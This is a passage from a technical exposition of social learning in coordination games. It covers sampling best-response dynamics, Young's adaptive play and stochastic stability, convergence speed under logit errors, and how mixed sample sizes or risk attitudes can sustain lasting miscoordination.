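There is a gap in this argument, because the population doesn't wait for action 1 to disappear before it adjusts the other two. Action 3 could lose ground in the meantime. It does so in this game when action 1 is common, because a newcomer who sees a 1 and a 3 chooses 2. Working through all possible samples gives

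dx₃/dt = x₃·(x₂ − x₁),

so action 3 shrinks as long as action 1 is more common than action 2. Start with 90 per cent playing 1, 9 per cent playing 2 and 1 per cent playing 3. Action 3 falls to about 0.36 per cent by the time action 1 is down to half of the population. It then recovers, and is back near 1 per cent when action 1 has fallen to 10 per cent. From there it grows at the expense of action 2 until everyone plays it.

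Oyama and colleagues close the gap in general with a transitivity theorem, which extends earlier work by the mathematician Charles Conley. Here it applies to the set of states where only actions 2 and 3 are in use. If populations near this set return to it, and populations inside it that start near universal 3 return to universal 3, then populations near universal 3 return there even after a disturbance that brings back action 1. This establishes local stability. To show that nearly every population reaches universal 3, they also prove that a population with some 3-players cannot drift into the states where no one plays action 3. Their main result is that the population converges to an iterated 1/k-dominant action from every starting state in which someone plays it, provided the distribution of sample sizes is k-good. The error-driven models of the 1990s make a different prediction for Young's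 game, where they select action 2.

### A partial converse for ordered actions

An iterated 1/k-dominant action guarantees a unique winner, but a game without one might have a unique winner too. The converse does hold for supermodular games, in which actions are ordered and moving up becomes more attractive when others move up. Oyama and colleagues assume that the distribution is k-good, has a finite mean and includes no samples smaller than k. Under these assumptions, an action attracts almost every starting point if and only if it is iterated 1/k-dominant. If the eliminations stop with several actions left and no sample produces a tie, the lowest and highest of these are both stable conventions, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

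The example adds a third option to the safe-choice game. In the original game, b gets 4 against another b-player and nothing against an a-player, while a gets 3 against b and, say, 3.2 against a. A "bilingual" player can deal with both kinds, but this lowers her payoff by c. She gets 4 − c against a b-player or another bilingual, and 3.2 − c against an a-player. Against a bilingual, b gets 4 and a gets 3.2. Suppose everyone sees four others.

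If c is above 0.75, the population still coordinates on a even when players can choose to be bilingual. A newcomer who sees one a-player and three b-players still chooses a, because she expects 3.05 from a and less than that, 3.8 − c, from being bilingual.

If c is below 0.2, the outcome reverses. A newcomer who sees three a-players and one bilingual estimates a payoff of 3.2 for a and 3.4 − c for being bilingual, so seeing one bilingual is enough to make her prefer that option to a. Once nobody plays a, b earns more than being bilingual because it avoids the cost c, and everyone ends up with b, the better convention. If c is between 0.2 and 0.75, neither elimination starts, and a and b are both stable. A bilingual option with a low enough cost can therefore lead the population to the better convention, even though nobody is bilingual in the end.

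### Whether the starting point can matter at all

All of these results assume that newcomers best respond to what they see. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Social Learning and the Shadow of the Past*, instead allow any rule that turns a sample into a choice, including random rules. They also allow for newcomers who see nobody. They find that whether a population's early history can have a lasting effect depends largely on the average number of observations.

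If newcomers make fewer than one observation on average, the population's starting state does not affect where it ends up, whatever rule they follow. Suppose the shares of a-players in two populations differ by d. A newcomer who makes j observations would see something different in the two populations with probability at most j·d, and she can choose differently only if she sees something different. The behaviour of newcomers in the two populations therefore differs by at most d times the average number of observations. Since that average is below one, the difference between the populations keeps shrinking, and they end up in the same state. The same holds when the average is exactly one, unless every newcomer makes exactly one observation.

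Heller and Mohlin show that a small change in how many users newcomers observe can determine whether a population coordinates. In one example, two technologies compete, and 99 per cent of newcomers copy one randomly chosen user. If the other 1 per cent see nobody and choose each technology half of the time, newcomers observe 0.99 users on average, and the population converges to an even split from every start. Convergence is slow, as halving the distance from an even split takes about 69 times the average length of a user's stay. If that 1 per cent instead see three users and follow the majority, the average rises to 1.02, and whichever technology starts with a majority takes over. Copying one user has no effect on the shares, so the population follows the same path as if everyone sampled three, but a hundred times more slowly.

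When people observe between one and two others on average, the distribution of sample sizes matters as well as the mean. If there are two actions and nobody sees more than two others, the graph of w(p) is a parabola or a straight line. A parabola meets the diagonal at most twice, and only one of those points can be stable. This is why samples of two produced no tipping point at u = 1.2, and they could not have produced two stable outcomes however people interpreted them.

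When newcomers observe more than two others on average, there is always some learning rule under which the population's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts. In Heller and Mohlin's example, a newcomer chooses action a if she sees it at least twice, chooses it with probability q if she sees it once, and never chooses it otherwise. If everyone sees three others and q = 0.32, each a-player leads to only 0.96 new ones on average when a is rare, so a dies out from a very small start. But a newcomer who sees a twice is more than twice as likely to choose it as one who sees it once, so a spreads if its initial share is above 3.8 per cent.

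That theorem guarantees only that a suitable rule exists, and best response need not be one. When everyone in the safe-choice game sees four others, the average sample size is twice the boundary value of two, but everyone still ends up playing the safe action from any start where someone plays it.

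## Samples of recent play, random errors and waiting times

A newcomer choosing a file format can ask colleagues what they use now or look up how recent exchanges went. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models people who rely on the record of recent exchanges and occasionally make mistakes. Over a very long time, these mistakes determine which convention prevails.

### Adaptive play

In each round of what Young called adaptive play, two people from a large population meet, one as the row player and one as the column player. A memory holds the last m rounds. Each player separately draws k of these rounds at random, notes what people in the other role did in them, and plays a best response to that sample. The new round enters the memory and the oldest drops out. With a small probability ε, a player ignores her sample and picks an action at random.

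Without mistakes, a convention lasts forever once it fills the memory. But if players look at the whole memory, they may never reach a convention. Suppose u = 1.2 and both players look at all of the last three rounds, so each follows the majority of what she sees. In the table, "ab" means that the row player chose a and the column player chose b.

| Last three rounds, oldest first | Row player sees | Column player sees | Next round |
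|---|---|---|---|
| ab, ab, ba | b, b, a | a, a, b | ba |
| ab, ba, ba | b, a, a | a, b, b | ab |
| ba, ba, ab | a, a, b | b, b, a | ab |
| ba, ab, ab | a, b, b | b, a, a | ba |

After the fourth line, the memory is the same as in the first, so the cycle repeats and the players mismatch in every round. Each keeps switching to the action that the other is about to leave.

Starting again from the first line, suppose each player now looks at only two of the three rounds, drawn at random. Two of the three pairs the row player might draw include the a, and one a in a pair is enough for her to choose a. Every pair the column player might draw includes an a, so both choose a in the next round with probability 2/3. After that, every possible sample leads both players to choose a, and the convention is complete two rounds later. The cycle continued only because both players kept reacting to the same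 events in the same way, and separate random samples break that symmetry.

*An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) describes a similar cycle in the battle of the sexes, where players remember two rounds and base their choices on both. When mistakes are very rare, players spend a third of their time in each convention and mismatch in every round of the remaining third.

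Young's theorem guarantees convergence to a convention if k is at most m/(L + 2). L is the number of switches players need to reach a strict equilibrium from the worst starting combination of actions, by the shortest route, if they switch to their best responses one at a time. In a strict equilibrium, each player's action is her only best response. In a two-action coordination game, one switch turns any mismatch into a match, so L = 1 and players may sample up to a third of the memory.

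The proof constructs a lucky run of samples. For k rounds, both players draw the same old rounds each time, so they repeat the same pair of actions. If the actions mismatch, with row playing a and column playing b, the row player then draws those k new rounds and switches to b, while the column player keeps drawing the old rounds and stays with b. After k matching rounds, both can draw samples that contain only b, and keep doing so until b fills the memory. The memory must be three times as long as the sample so that it still holds the old rounds when they are needed. Such a run is improbable, but it has some minimum probability from any starting point, so it happens eventually. In two-action coordination games, any sample smaller than the memory is enough, as with the two rounds out of three above.

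### Records of the past and current choices

A record of recent play includes the actions of people who may since have switched or left. If a player chooses action a by mistake and corrects herself at once, the mistake stays in a 30-round record for another 30 rounds, during which many players may sample it. Newcomers who sample current choices can see it only until she switches back.

The order of events matters as well. In Young's model an old round is as likely to be drawn as the latest one until it drops out of the memory, after which nobody can draw it. Two memories with the same share of a can therefore develop differently. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) identifies this as a reason why finite memories are ill-suited to studying behaviour near a mixed equilibrium. It proposes that the chance of drawing a round should fall by a constant factor β with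 each later round. At β = 0.9, a round from ten rounds ago is about a third as likely to be drawn as the latest. The weighted share of a then contains everything a player needs to know about the record. If that share is p for both roles, its expected change per round is

(1 − β)·(w(p) − p).

This equation differs from the one for agents who sample current choices only by the factor 1 − β, which affects only the speed. A long, smoothly fading record therefore leads to the same average behaviour as a large population.

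A large population that samples current choices follows its most likely course, given by w(p) − p. Young's convergence result instead depends on runs of samples that Oyama and colleagues call "unusual (though inevitable)". With a finite memory, incomplete sampling and no mistakes, players in two-action coordination games always end up in a convention, even if w(p) − p would pull them back to a mixture. But if the memory is long, the run of samples needed to leave the mixture may take longer to occur than anyone could wait.

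Kaniovski and Young (1995), in *Learning dynamics in games with stochastic perturbations*, start from fictitious play, in which players best respond to the frequencies of all past actions by the other side. They add incomplete samples, varying payoffs and unexplained errors. Because the record keeps every round, one more round after the first 1,000 changes the recorded frequencies by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and the effect of each new round keeps shrinking. The process therefore settles down, whereas with a memory of fixed length, mistakes can overturn a convention repeatedly. Kaniovski and Young proved that in two-action games the process converges with probability one to a point close to a stable Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may be mixed if, for example, one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. In a coordination game, only the two conventions are stable,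 and early chance events can permanently determine which one the players approach.

### Counting the mistakes needed to change a convention

When players make mistakes with any positive probability ε, no state lasts forever. Adaptive play then has a long-run distribution, which gives the share of time the process spends in each state and doesn't depend on the starting point. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not approach zero as ε approaches zero. In most games, the process spends nearly all its time in one convention when mistakes are rare enough.

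We can find it by counting the mistakes needed to leave each convention. In this example, players sample ten rounds from a memory of 30, and u = 1.2. If five column players in convention b choose a by mistake within a short period, a row player whose sample includes all five chooses a, because a is the better action against an even split. If enough row players draw such samples, a can start to appear in column players' samples too, and the population can move to convention a with no further mistakes. Leaving convention a takes six mistakes, because b is not the better choice when only five of the ten sampled players chose it.

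The probability of leaving convention b is thus of order ε⁵, and that of leaving a is ε⁶. If mistakes become ten times as rare, b lasts about 100,000 times as long and a about a million times as long. The ratio of time spent in a to time spent in b therefore grows tenfold, and it grows without limit as ε goes to zero. In general, mistakes must make up a share 1/(1+u) of the sample for the population to leave b and u/(1+u) for it to leave a, so the risk-dominant convention is the harder one to leave. In the safe-choice game, where u = 3.2, leaving b takes three mistakes and leaving a takes eight, so the population spends nearly all of its time in a, which gives everyone a lower payoff than b.

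When samples are small, rounding up to a whole number of mistakes can make the two conventions equally hard to leave. With u = 1.2 and samples of three, leaving either convention takes two mistakes, so both are stochastically stable. Samples of two favour a, because leaving a takes two mistakes and leaving the other convention takes one.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, reached the same conclusion for two-action games using a model without samples or memory. In their model, the more successful action spreads through a finite population, while random mutations occur in every period. The number of mutations needed to leave a convention depends on the population size. With 100 agents and u = 1.2, about 46 must mutate to leave convention b and about 55 to leave a. In adaptive play, the corresponding numbers depend on the sample, not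 on the population size.

Neither model makes the probability of a mistake depend on how much payoff the agent loses by it. Under logit choice, agents make a mistake less often the more payoff they would lose. *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) treats both kinds of error with one method, which adds up the improbability of each step along the most likely route out of a convention. Each step that requires a mistake adds the same amount when mistakes are equally likely, but adds the payoff that the agent gives up when errors are logit.

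For fully informed agents in the standard game, the sum of these payoffs is proportional to 1/(1+u) for leaving b and u²/(1+u) for leaving a. The ratio is u² instead of u, so the risk-dominant convention is favored by a wider margin. In less symmetric games, the choice of error model can change which convention is selected. Staudigl concludes from the work since 1993 that these methods will not yield a robust theory of which equilibrium people select.

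### Errors and samples that depend on the stakes

People may take more care when they have more to lose from a wrong choice. Ille's *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* builds this into adaptive play. The relevant loss is what a player gives up by choosing the other action when everyone else follows the convention. In the standard game, this loss is u under convention a and 1 under convention b. Players with more to lose take larger samples, make fewer mistakes, or both.

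In a symmetric game, this only strengthens the earlier result. If u = 1.2 and players sample twelve rounds under convention a and ten under b, leaving a takes seven mistakes instead of six, and leaving b still takes five.

When row and column players have different payoffs, sample size and error rate have separate effects. A row player changes her action after seeing mistakes by column players, so the change depends on the size of her sample and how often they make errors. Suppose a wrong choice reduces the players' payoffs by the following amounts.

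| | Loss under convention a | Loss under convention b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player** | 2 | 3 |
| **Column player** | 7 | 3 |

If everyone samples 30 rounds, the easiest way to leave convention a is for column players to make 12 mistakes, which is enough to make row players switch if they can switch when tied. The easiest way to leave convention b takes only nine mistakes by row players, so a is stochastically stable. Suppose instead that each sample size is ten times the loss. Row players then sample only 20 rounds under convention a, and eight mistakes are enough to make them switch. Column players under convention b still sample 30 rounds and need to see nine mistakes, so b is now harder to leave than a.

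Ille's formulas give a different answer if the stakes affect errors instead. If all samples stay at 30 and the probability of a mistake is ε raised to the power of the loss, the most likely way out of convention a has a probability of order ε⁴², compared with ε²⁷ for b, so a remains stochastically stable. A modeller who assumes people are more careful when they have more to lose therefore has to decide whether they gather more information or control their impulses better.

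Ille also questions whether it makes sense to let errors vanish. When the population is close to an even balance between two conventions, a wrong choice barely lowers a player's payoff, so players who respond to stakes experiment freely. Their random play keeps the population near the balance. If the conventions are about equally strong, the population can fluctuate around a mixed state indefinitely without forming a convention. If it starts in a sufficiently strong convention, it may never make the transition on which stochastic stability depends. Counting mistakes identifies the more durable convention, but it doesn't establish that either one will form.

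### How long the selected convention takes to appear

The predicted outcome may also take too long to arrive to be of practical use. Suppose the 100 agents with u = 1.2 all play b, and each switches to a by mistake with probability 1 per cent per period while everyone else adjusts at once. For the population to move to a, at least 46 agents must err in the same period. The probability of this is about 4 in 10⁶⁴, so for practical purposes the population stays at b. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in large populations whose members meet at random.

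Ellison found that local interaction can greatly shorten the wait. In the model, agents sit on a ring and each plays only with the neighbour on either side. With u above 1, an agent who has one neighbour playing a and one playing b chooses a. Two adjacent mistakes are then enough for a to start spreading through a ring of b-players. Each of the two has a neighbour playing a and so stays with a, and the agents on either side of the pair switch to a. Two adjacent b-players in a ring of a-players both switch back. With 1,000 agents and an error rate of 1 per cent, a pair of adjacent mistakes appears about once every ten periods. In a ring of a million, about 100 pairs appear in every period, so a larger population needn't wait longer.

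Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, showed that the wait can also be short without neighbourhoods, as long as errors are small but not vanishingly so. In their model, one agent at a time revises her action by logit choice, knowing either the exact population state or the actions of k randomly drawn others. If she estimates that a pays d more than b, she chooses a with probability

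1/(1 + e^(−d/η)).

When everyone plays b, d is −1. A revising agent then chooses a with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/η)), which Kreindler and Young call the initial error rate. An error rate of 5 per cent corresponds to η of about 0.34. The same equations also describe agents who never err but have fixed personal tastes for one action or the other.

Kreindler and Young start with everyone playing b and call selection fast if the expected time until half of the population plays a, measured in revisions per agent, stays below a limit that does not depend on population size. In a large population, selection is fast if the response curve stays above the 45-degree line from 0 to one half. If the curve touches or crosses the line before one half, the population gets stuck. If it dips below the line, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents.

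Errors lift the left end of the curve off the corner, and with enough of them the curve clears the diagonal. For fully informed agents, an initial error rate above about 12 per cent (η above 1/2) is enough for every u greater than 1. With fewer errors, a must be more valuable. Writing β for 1/η in this formula, Kreindler and Young prove that selection is fast if

u > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 1.

At an error rate of 5 per cent, this requires u to exceed 1.81. Solving their equations numerically gives an exact threshold of about 1.74. At 1 per cent the threshold is about 7.1, so a small reduction in errors can raise it considerably.

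Sampling lowers the u needed for fast selection. If u exceeds k − 1, a single a-player in a sample of k makes a the better choice, so selection is fast at every level of error. With samples of three, the threshold is therefore at most 2, even where fully informed agents would need 7.1. A much smaller u is often enough. For example, with u = 1.2 and an error rate of 5 per cent, the share playing a rises to about 8 per cent and stops if agents know the population state exactly. If they see three others instead, a majority plays a after about 14 revisions per agent, and the share settles near 93 per cent.

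Without errors, the same samples of three produce majority rule, and a population that starts with b stays there. Errors can move it towards a because samples vary. When few people play a, most samples contain no a-players, which barely lowers the chance of choosing a. But a sample with one a-player in three raises that chance from 5 to 31 per cent. Samples that overstate a's share of the population therefore raise the average chance of choosing a by more than samples that understate it lower it. Osawa uses the same average dynamic in the sampling logit model.

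Fast selection leaves coordination incomplete. When 93 per cent play a, about one meeting in eight is still a mismatch, and this continues for as long as the errors do.

Kreindler and Young report waits of 20 to 50 revisions per agent at error rates of about 5 per cent, similar to Ellison's results for local interaction. In their equation, when agents are fully informed and the new action is worth twice as much as the old one, the new action reaches a 99 per cent share after about 17 revisions per agent. Close to the threshold the wait is longer, because the new action spreads slowly where the curve is only just above the diagonal. Cutting the distance between u and the threshold to a quarter roughly doubles the time spent in this slow stretch. The wait in calendar time depends on how often agents revise. If firms reconsider a technical standard every three years, 17 revisions take about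 50 years.

When people interact over a network, the level of error affects how different structures compare. Kreindler and Young cite work by Montanari and Saberi, who found that when errors are very rare, tight local clusters speed up the spread of a better action and long-distance links slow it down. Diseases show the opposite pattern, because one infected contact can be enough to pass on an infection, whereas an agent in a coordination game needs enough of her contacts to have switched before she does.

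Network structure matters less when errors are larger. *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, also by Kreindler and Young, shows that wide adoption takes at most 80 revision periods on average in any network, provided that agents follow logit choice with an error rate of at least 5 per cent and the new action is worth at least two and a half times as much as the old one. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, establishes a limit that also covers directed networks, where one agent may observe another who doesn't observe her. Such limits are useful because researchers seldom know the exact network, and its links keep changing.

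## How mixed sample sizes can keep miscoordination stable

If all newcomers see the same number of others, and that number is at least two, a rare action either dies out or takes over. If some newcomers see two others and the rest see a great many, the rare action can spread for a while and then stop spreading.

### A mixture that lasts

Suppose nearly everyone plays b in the standard game with u = 1.5. A share x of newcomers see two others, and the rest see so many that they know p almost exactly.

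As at u = 1.2, a newcomer who sees two others chooses a if at least one of them plays it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). A well-informed newcomer chooses a only if p is at least 0.4, the mixed equilibrium. Below that point, only newcomers with small samples choose a, so

w(p) = x·p(2 − p).

The share playing a stays constant when w(p) = p, which requires x(2 − p) = 1, or

p = 2 − 1/x.

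With x = 0.55, this gives p = 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If 10 per cent play a, 10.5 per cent of newcomers choose it, so its share grows. If 30 per cent play a, 28 per cent of newcomers choose it, so its share shrinks.

While a is rare, each a-player appears in an average of 1.1 small samples during her stay, and almost every appearance persuades a newcomer to play a. As a becomes more common, more small samples contain two a-players. The second has no effect, because one is enough to persuade the newcomer. If everyone had a small sample, this overlap would slow the spread of a without stopping it. Here 45 per cent of newcomers refuse a altogether, so the overlap stops its growth at 18 per cent of the population.

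The slope of w at that point is 2x(1 − p) = 0.9. This is just below 1, so the mixture is stable, but the population returns to it slowly. After a small disturbance, the population takes about seven average stays to halve its distance from the mixture.

Above p = 0.4, the well-informed newcomers all choose a as well. The share of newcomers choosing a jumps from 35 to 80 per cent, and the population moves to convention a. A population that starts with some a-players but fewer than 40 per cent ends up at the mixture instead.

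At the mixture, 30 per cent of meetings are mismatches, and the average payoff is 0.72. Everyone could earn 1 under convention b or 1.5 under convention a.

### The two peaks in the slope

With a common sample size, the curve w(p) has one steep part, and any interior crossing lies there. Mixing small and large samples gives the curve two steep parts with a flatter part between them. Arigapudi and colleagues explain that the curve's slope at a crossing on the flatter part can be below 1, which makes the crossing stable.

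In the example, the newcomers with two observations make the curve steep at the left edge, where its slope is 1.1. The slope then falls steadily to 0.66 just before p = 0.4. At p = 0.4, the well-informed newcomers change their choice, which makes the curve steep again.

The large samples must be large enough to keep these two parts separate. For x = 0.55, replacing the exact knowledge of the other 45 per cent with a finite sample gives the following results.

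| Size of the large samples | Stable share playing a | Starting share above which a wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 0% |
| 40 | 19% | 24% |
| 100 | 18% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 38% |
| Unlimited | 18% | 40% |

With samples of 30, chance leads enough of the better-informed newcomers to choose action *a* that its share never stops growing. Samples of 40 barely sustain a mixture, and a modest disturbance would push the population out of it.

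Population size also matters, because in a finite population a can vanish by chance, and no newcomer can see it after that. Among 1,000 agents, the number of a-players fluctuates around 182 with a standard deviation of roughly 39, so the mixture can last a long time. Among 100 agents, the mean is 18 and the standard deviation about 12, so a would probably disappear before long.

### The general result

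The theorem of Arigapudi and colleagues applies far beyond samples of two. For u above 1, it covers any mix of sample sizes in which every sample is smaller than u + 1 and some newcomers see more than one agent. Giving some of the agents much larger samples then creates a stable mixture, provided their share falls within a certain range. For u below 1, the same holds with the two actions swapped.

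Before the change, every newcomer chooses a if she sees it at all. Let v(p) be the probability that she does. The ratio v(p)/p starts at the mean sample size, which is above 1, and falls as p rises. After the change, a share x of newcomers still have small samples, and the others refuse a as long as p is clearly below the mixed equilibrium, so w(p) is close to x·v(p) in that range. The proof uses an x large enough that x·v(p)/p starts above 1, but small enough that it drops below 1 before p reaches the mixed equilibrium. The graph of w(p) must then cross the diagonal from above to below, and that crossing is the stable mixture.

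It follows that for every u except 1, some distribution of sample sizes sustains a mixture. The exception makes sense if agents settle ties with a fair coin. In that case, when u = 1, newcomers with samples of three or more favour the majority action and those with smaller samples favour neither, so no group sustains the minority action.

### A narrow window

The theorem doesn't specify how much mismatch to expect. In the example with u = 1.5 and unlimited large samples, the outcome for a population that starts with a few a-players depends on x as follows.

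| Share of newcomers who see two others | Long-run share playing a | Meetings that are mismatches | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 51% | 4% | 8% | 0.93 |
| 55% | 18% | 30% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 33% | 44% | 0.61 |
| 62% | 39% | 47% | 0.60 |
| More than 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 1.5 |

Better information can therefore leave everyone worse off. If 65 per cent of newcomers see two others, a spreads to the whole population and everyone earns 1.5. If large samples for some of these newcomers reduce that share to 60 per cent, a stops at a third of the population and the average payoff is 0.61. If large samples for more of them reduce it to 50 per cent, everyone adopts b and earns 1.

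Arigapudi and colleagues state that a stable mixture exists at u = 1.5 for any x between 0.5 and 0.6. The k-good condition of Oyama and colleagues guarantees convergence to a when x exceeds two thirds. The exact boundary for this game is 0.625, between those two values. For any u between 1 and 2, the boundary is (1 + u)/(1 + 2u), which approaches two thirds as u falls to 1 and 0.6 as u rises to 2. The two-thirds rule covers every game in which a is risk-dominant, so it is slightly stricter than necessary for most of them.

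The window moves in more lopsided games but remains narrow. In the safe-choice game with samples of four, it runs from 25 to 36 per cent. With u = 9.5 and samples of ten, it runs from 10 to 15 per cent.

People can also earn more on average in a lasting mixture than under one of the conventions. If 30 per cent of newcomers in the safe-choice game see four others, the share of people playing safe settles at 12 per cent. Under the original payoffs, people then earn 3.46 on average, which is less than the 4 they would earn if everyone took the risky action but more than the 3.2 they would earn if everyone played safe. If 40 per cent saw four others, the population would coordinate perfectly on the safe action and earn only 3.2.

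In a single population, the mismatch rate is 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed one half. Higher rates require two groups that prefer different outcomes.

### More actions

In an online appendix, Arigapudi and colleagues consider games with any number of actions, where matching actions give positive payoffs and mismatched actions give zero. They show that if everyone has the same sample size of at least two, every efficient convention is locally stable. (A convention is efficient if no other convention is better for one side without being worse for the other.) This is weaker than the result for two actions, because it doesn't rule out that a mixture of actions is also stable. They also show that when the two sides prefer different actions, giving some agents large samples can sustain a mixture of those two actions even if others are available, provided the others have low enough payoffs.

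In the one-population example, an extra action can have a higher payoff than this and still die out. Suppose a third file format, c, appears in the mixture of 18 per cent a and 82 per cent b, and a match on c is worth 1.3. Each c-player appears in 1.1 small samples on average. In 82 per cent of these, the other agent plays b and the newcomer chooses c. In the rest, the other agent plays a and the newcomer chooses a. Each c-player therefore leads about 0.9 newcomers to choose c during her stay, so c dies out. The same happens to any format worth less than a, while a format worth more than a would spread.

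### Group effort

The appendix also shows that mixtures can last in the minimum-effort game, where high effort pays off only if everyone in the group chooses it. If some newcomers see the lowest effort in each of k past rounds, a mixture can last for any k below 1/(1 − c), where c is the cost of high effort, as long as the other newcomers see enough rounds.

Suppose groups have seven members and c = 0.5. One newcomer in six sees a single round, and the others see a great many. A newcomer who sees only one round chooses low effort if that round was spoiled. If we count all seven players in an observed round, the share of slackers, who choose low effort, settles at about 5 per cent. The appendix counts N players in one result and N − 1 in another, and the exact window depends on which count is used. The slackers spoil 31 per cent of rounds, but the well-informed newcomers still choose high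 effort because it needs to succeed only half of the time to be worth its cost.

What counts as a small sample depends on the kind of observation. If newcomers in this game see individual players' efforts instead of the results of whole rounds, any k from two to nine can support a mixture. Even one slacker among nine observed players implies only a 49 per cent chance that six randomly chosen partners will all make the effort.

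According to the appendix, the high-effort convention is stable for fewer distributions of sample sizes when groups are larger or effort costs more, in line with experiments. Izquierdo Millán and Izquierdo Millán (2025) also find in *Statistical inference in games* that sampling best-response dynamics capture the effects of group size and the cost-to-benefit ratio in experiments on such games. This agreement with experiments supports the model's account of when conventions survive, but it is not evidence that real groups settle at a mixture.

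### Differences in attitude to risk

Like differences in sample size, differences in agents' rates of logit errors or attitudes to risk can sustain a mixture. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) shows this for attitudes to risk when agents know exactly how common each action is.

In their example, a match on a pays 4 and a match on b pays 2. In a mismatch, the b-player gets 3 and the a-player gets nothing. Risk-seeking agents, 30 per cent of the population, prefer a once about 2 per cent of others play it. The rest are risk-averse and prefer b until 88 per cent play a. If the risk-seeking agents play a and the risk-averse agents play b, nobody wants to switch. The average payoff is then 1.97, slightly less than the 2 everyone would earn under convention b and less than half the 4 they would earn under convention a.

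This split can survive rare mistakes better than either convention. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that a large population spends almost all its time in this split if mistakes are rare enough and the risk-seeking share lies within certain limits, which are 4 and 76 per cent in the example. Such limits exist only if the two groups' thresholds for switching to *a* are more than 50 percentage points apart.

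Better information wouldn't end this split, because both groups already know the shares. But the risk-seeking agents earn less on average, 1.2 compared with 2.3, so a process that favours high earners would work against them.

### Why small samples might persist

In the mixture with u = 1.5 and x = 0.55, action a has a payoff of 0.27 and b has a payoff of 0.82. The well-informed newcomers all choose b. A third of those with two observations choose a, so their group's average payoff is 0.64, 22 per cent less than that of the well-informed. Arigapudi and colleagues ask why the agents with two observations don't learn to take larger samples, or disappear from the population.

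If the less successful type became rarer, x would fall towards one half and the mixture would gradually give way to convention b. The difference in earnings would shrink too, so the last stage would be slow, but nothing in the model would stop it.

Limited sampling can be an advantage. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, study players who imagine trying each action once and choose the one with the better result. In their variant of the stag hunt, a cooperation game, the worst outcome is to let down a willing partner. Two of these one-trial players always end up cooperating unless both start out certain that the other won't, whereas two fully rational players may get stuck without cooperating. On average, a rational newcomer therefore does worse against one-trial players than those players do against each other, and cannot invade. This advantage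 depends on particular pairs adjusting to each other, so it doesn't carry over to the sampling model, where everyone faces the same population. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty leave the cost of sampling to future work.

Arigapudi and colleagues give two reasons why small samples might persist. First, novices keep arriving, such as first-time home buyers who deal with seasoned investors, so the share of people with little data need not fall even if every individual learns. Second, more data may be costly or hard to get, partly because estate agents are biased.

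This is a good answer for markets with high turnover, but the inflow has to be the right size, because the result depends on the share of choices that people make on small samples. If everyone makes one choice as a novice and one after becoming well informed, novices make half of all choices, which is too few to sustain a mixture at u = 1.5. In the safe-choice game, novices who see four others need to make between 25 and 36 per cent of all choices, so people could make two well-informed choices after their first. Turnover alone does not keep the novices' share within these limits.

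The cost of information could keep the mix of sample sizes stable. The model takes sample sizes as given, but suppose that newcomers with two observations can pay 0.1 per meeting to learn p exactly. With u = 1.5, knowing p is worth exactly 0.1 when 6 per cent of the population plays a, which happens when 51.6 per cent of newcomers don't pay. If more newcomers declined to pay, a would spread, mistakes would reduce payoffs more, and paying would become worthwhile. If fewer declined, a would become rarer and knowing p would be worth less than 0.1. About 11 per cent of meetings would continue to be mismatches.

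The share of the population playing a in this mixture shrinks as the cost of information falls. At a cost of 0.01, it would be only about half a per cent. *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (2022), which studies players who pay for each observation, likewise finds a justification for Nash equilibrium when sampling costs vanish. If information costs more than about 0.18 per meeting, nobody at the mixture buys it, and the whole population comes to play a.

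The other reason Arigapudi and colleagues offer is psychological. Tversky and Kahneman described a "law of small numbers" in 1971, the mistaken belief that a small sample closely reflects the population it came from. Someone with this belief sees little point in collecting more data, even if doing so is easy.

The bias can explain why newcomers start with too little information, but not why they would ignore their later experience. An a-player in the mixture fails to match in 82 per cent of her meetings, yet the model assumes that she keeps her action for as long as a b-player keeps hers. With x = 0.55, each a-player brings in at most 1.1 new a-players during an average stay, so a would die out if a-players gave up their action more than 10 per cent sooner than b-players. The mixture is therefore more plausible where people choose only once or can't easily reverse their choice than where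 they meet often and can switch after a few failures.

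## Two groups that prefer different outcomes

In a single population, at most half of all meetings can be mismatches, and a mixture lasts only if the share of people with small samples falls within a narrow range. Neither limit applies when two groups that prefer different actions play against each other. For example, buyers deal only with sellers, so a new buyer asks how sellers behave and a new seller asks how buyers behave. Each group can then keep choosing the action it prefers, even though most meetings end in a mismatch.

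### The two-group model

Every meeting pairs a member of group 1 with a member of group 2. Each cell of the table lists group 1's payoff first.

| | Group 2 member plays a | Group 2 member plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Group 1 member plays a** | u₁, u₂ | 0, 0 |
| **Group 1 member plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The groups prefer different outcomes when u₁ is above 1 and u₂ is below 1. For example, if group 1 in a battle of the sexes values a at 5 and b at 1, then u₁ = 5. If group 2 values a at 1 and b at 5, dividing its payoffs by 5 gives u₂ = 1/5.

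Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two groups that play a. Newcomers in each group sample the other group, so Arigapudi and colleagues write

dp₁/dt = w₁(p₂) − p₁ and dp₂/dt = w₂(p₁) − p₂,

where w₁ and w₂ have the same form as before, each with its own payoff and its own distribution of sample sizes:

wᵢ(p) = Σ θᵢ(k) · Pr(X(k, p) ≥ k/(uᵢ + 1)).

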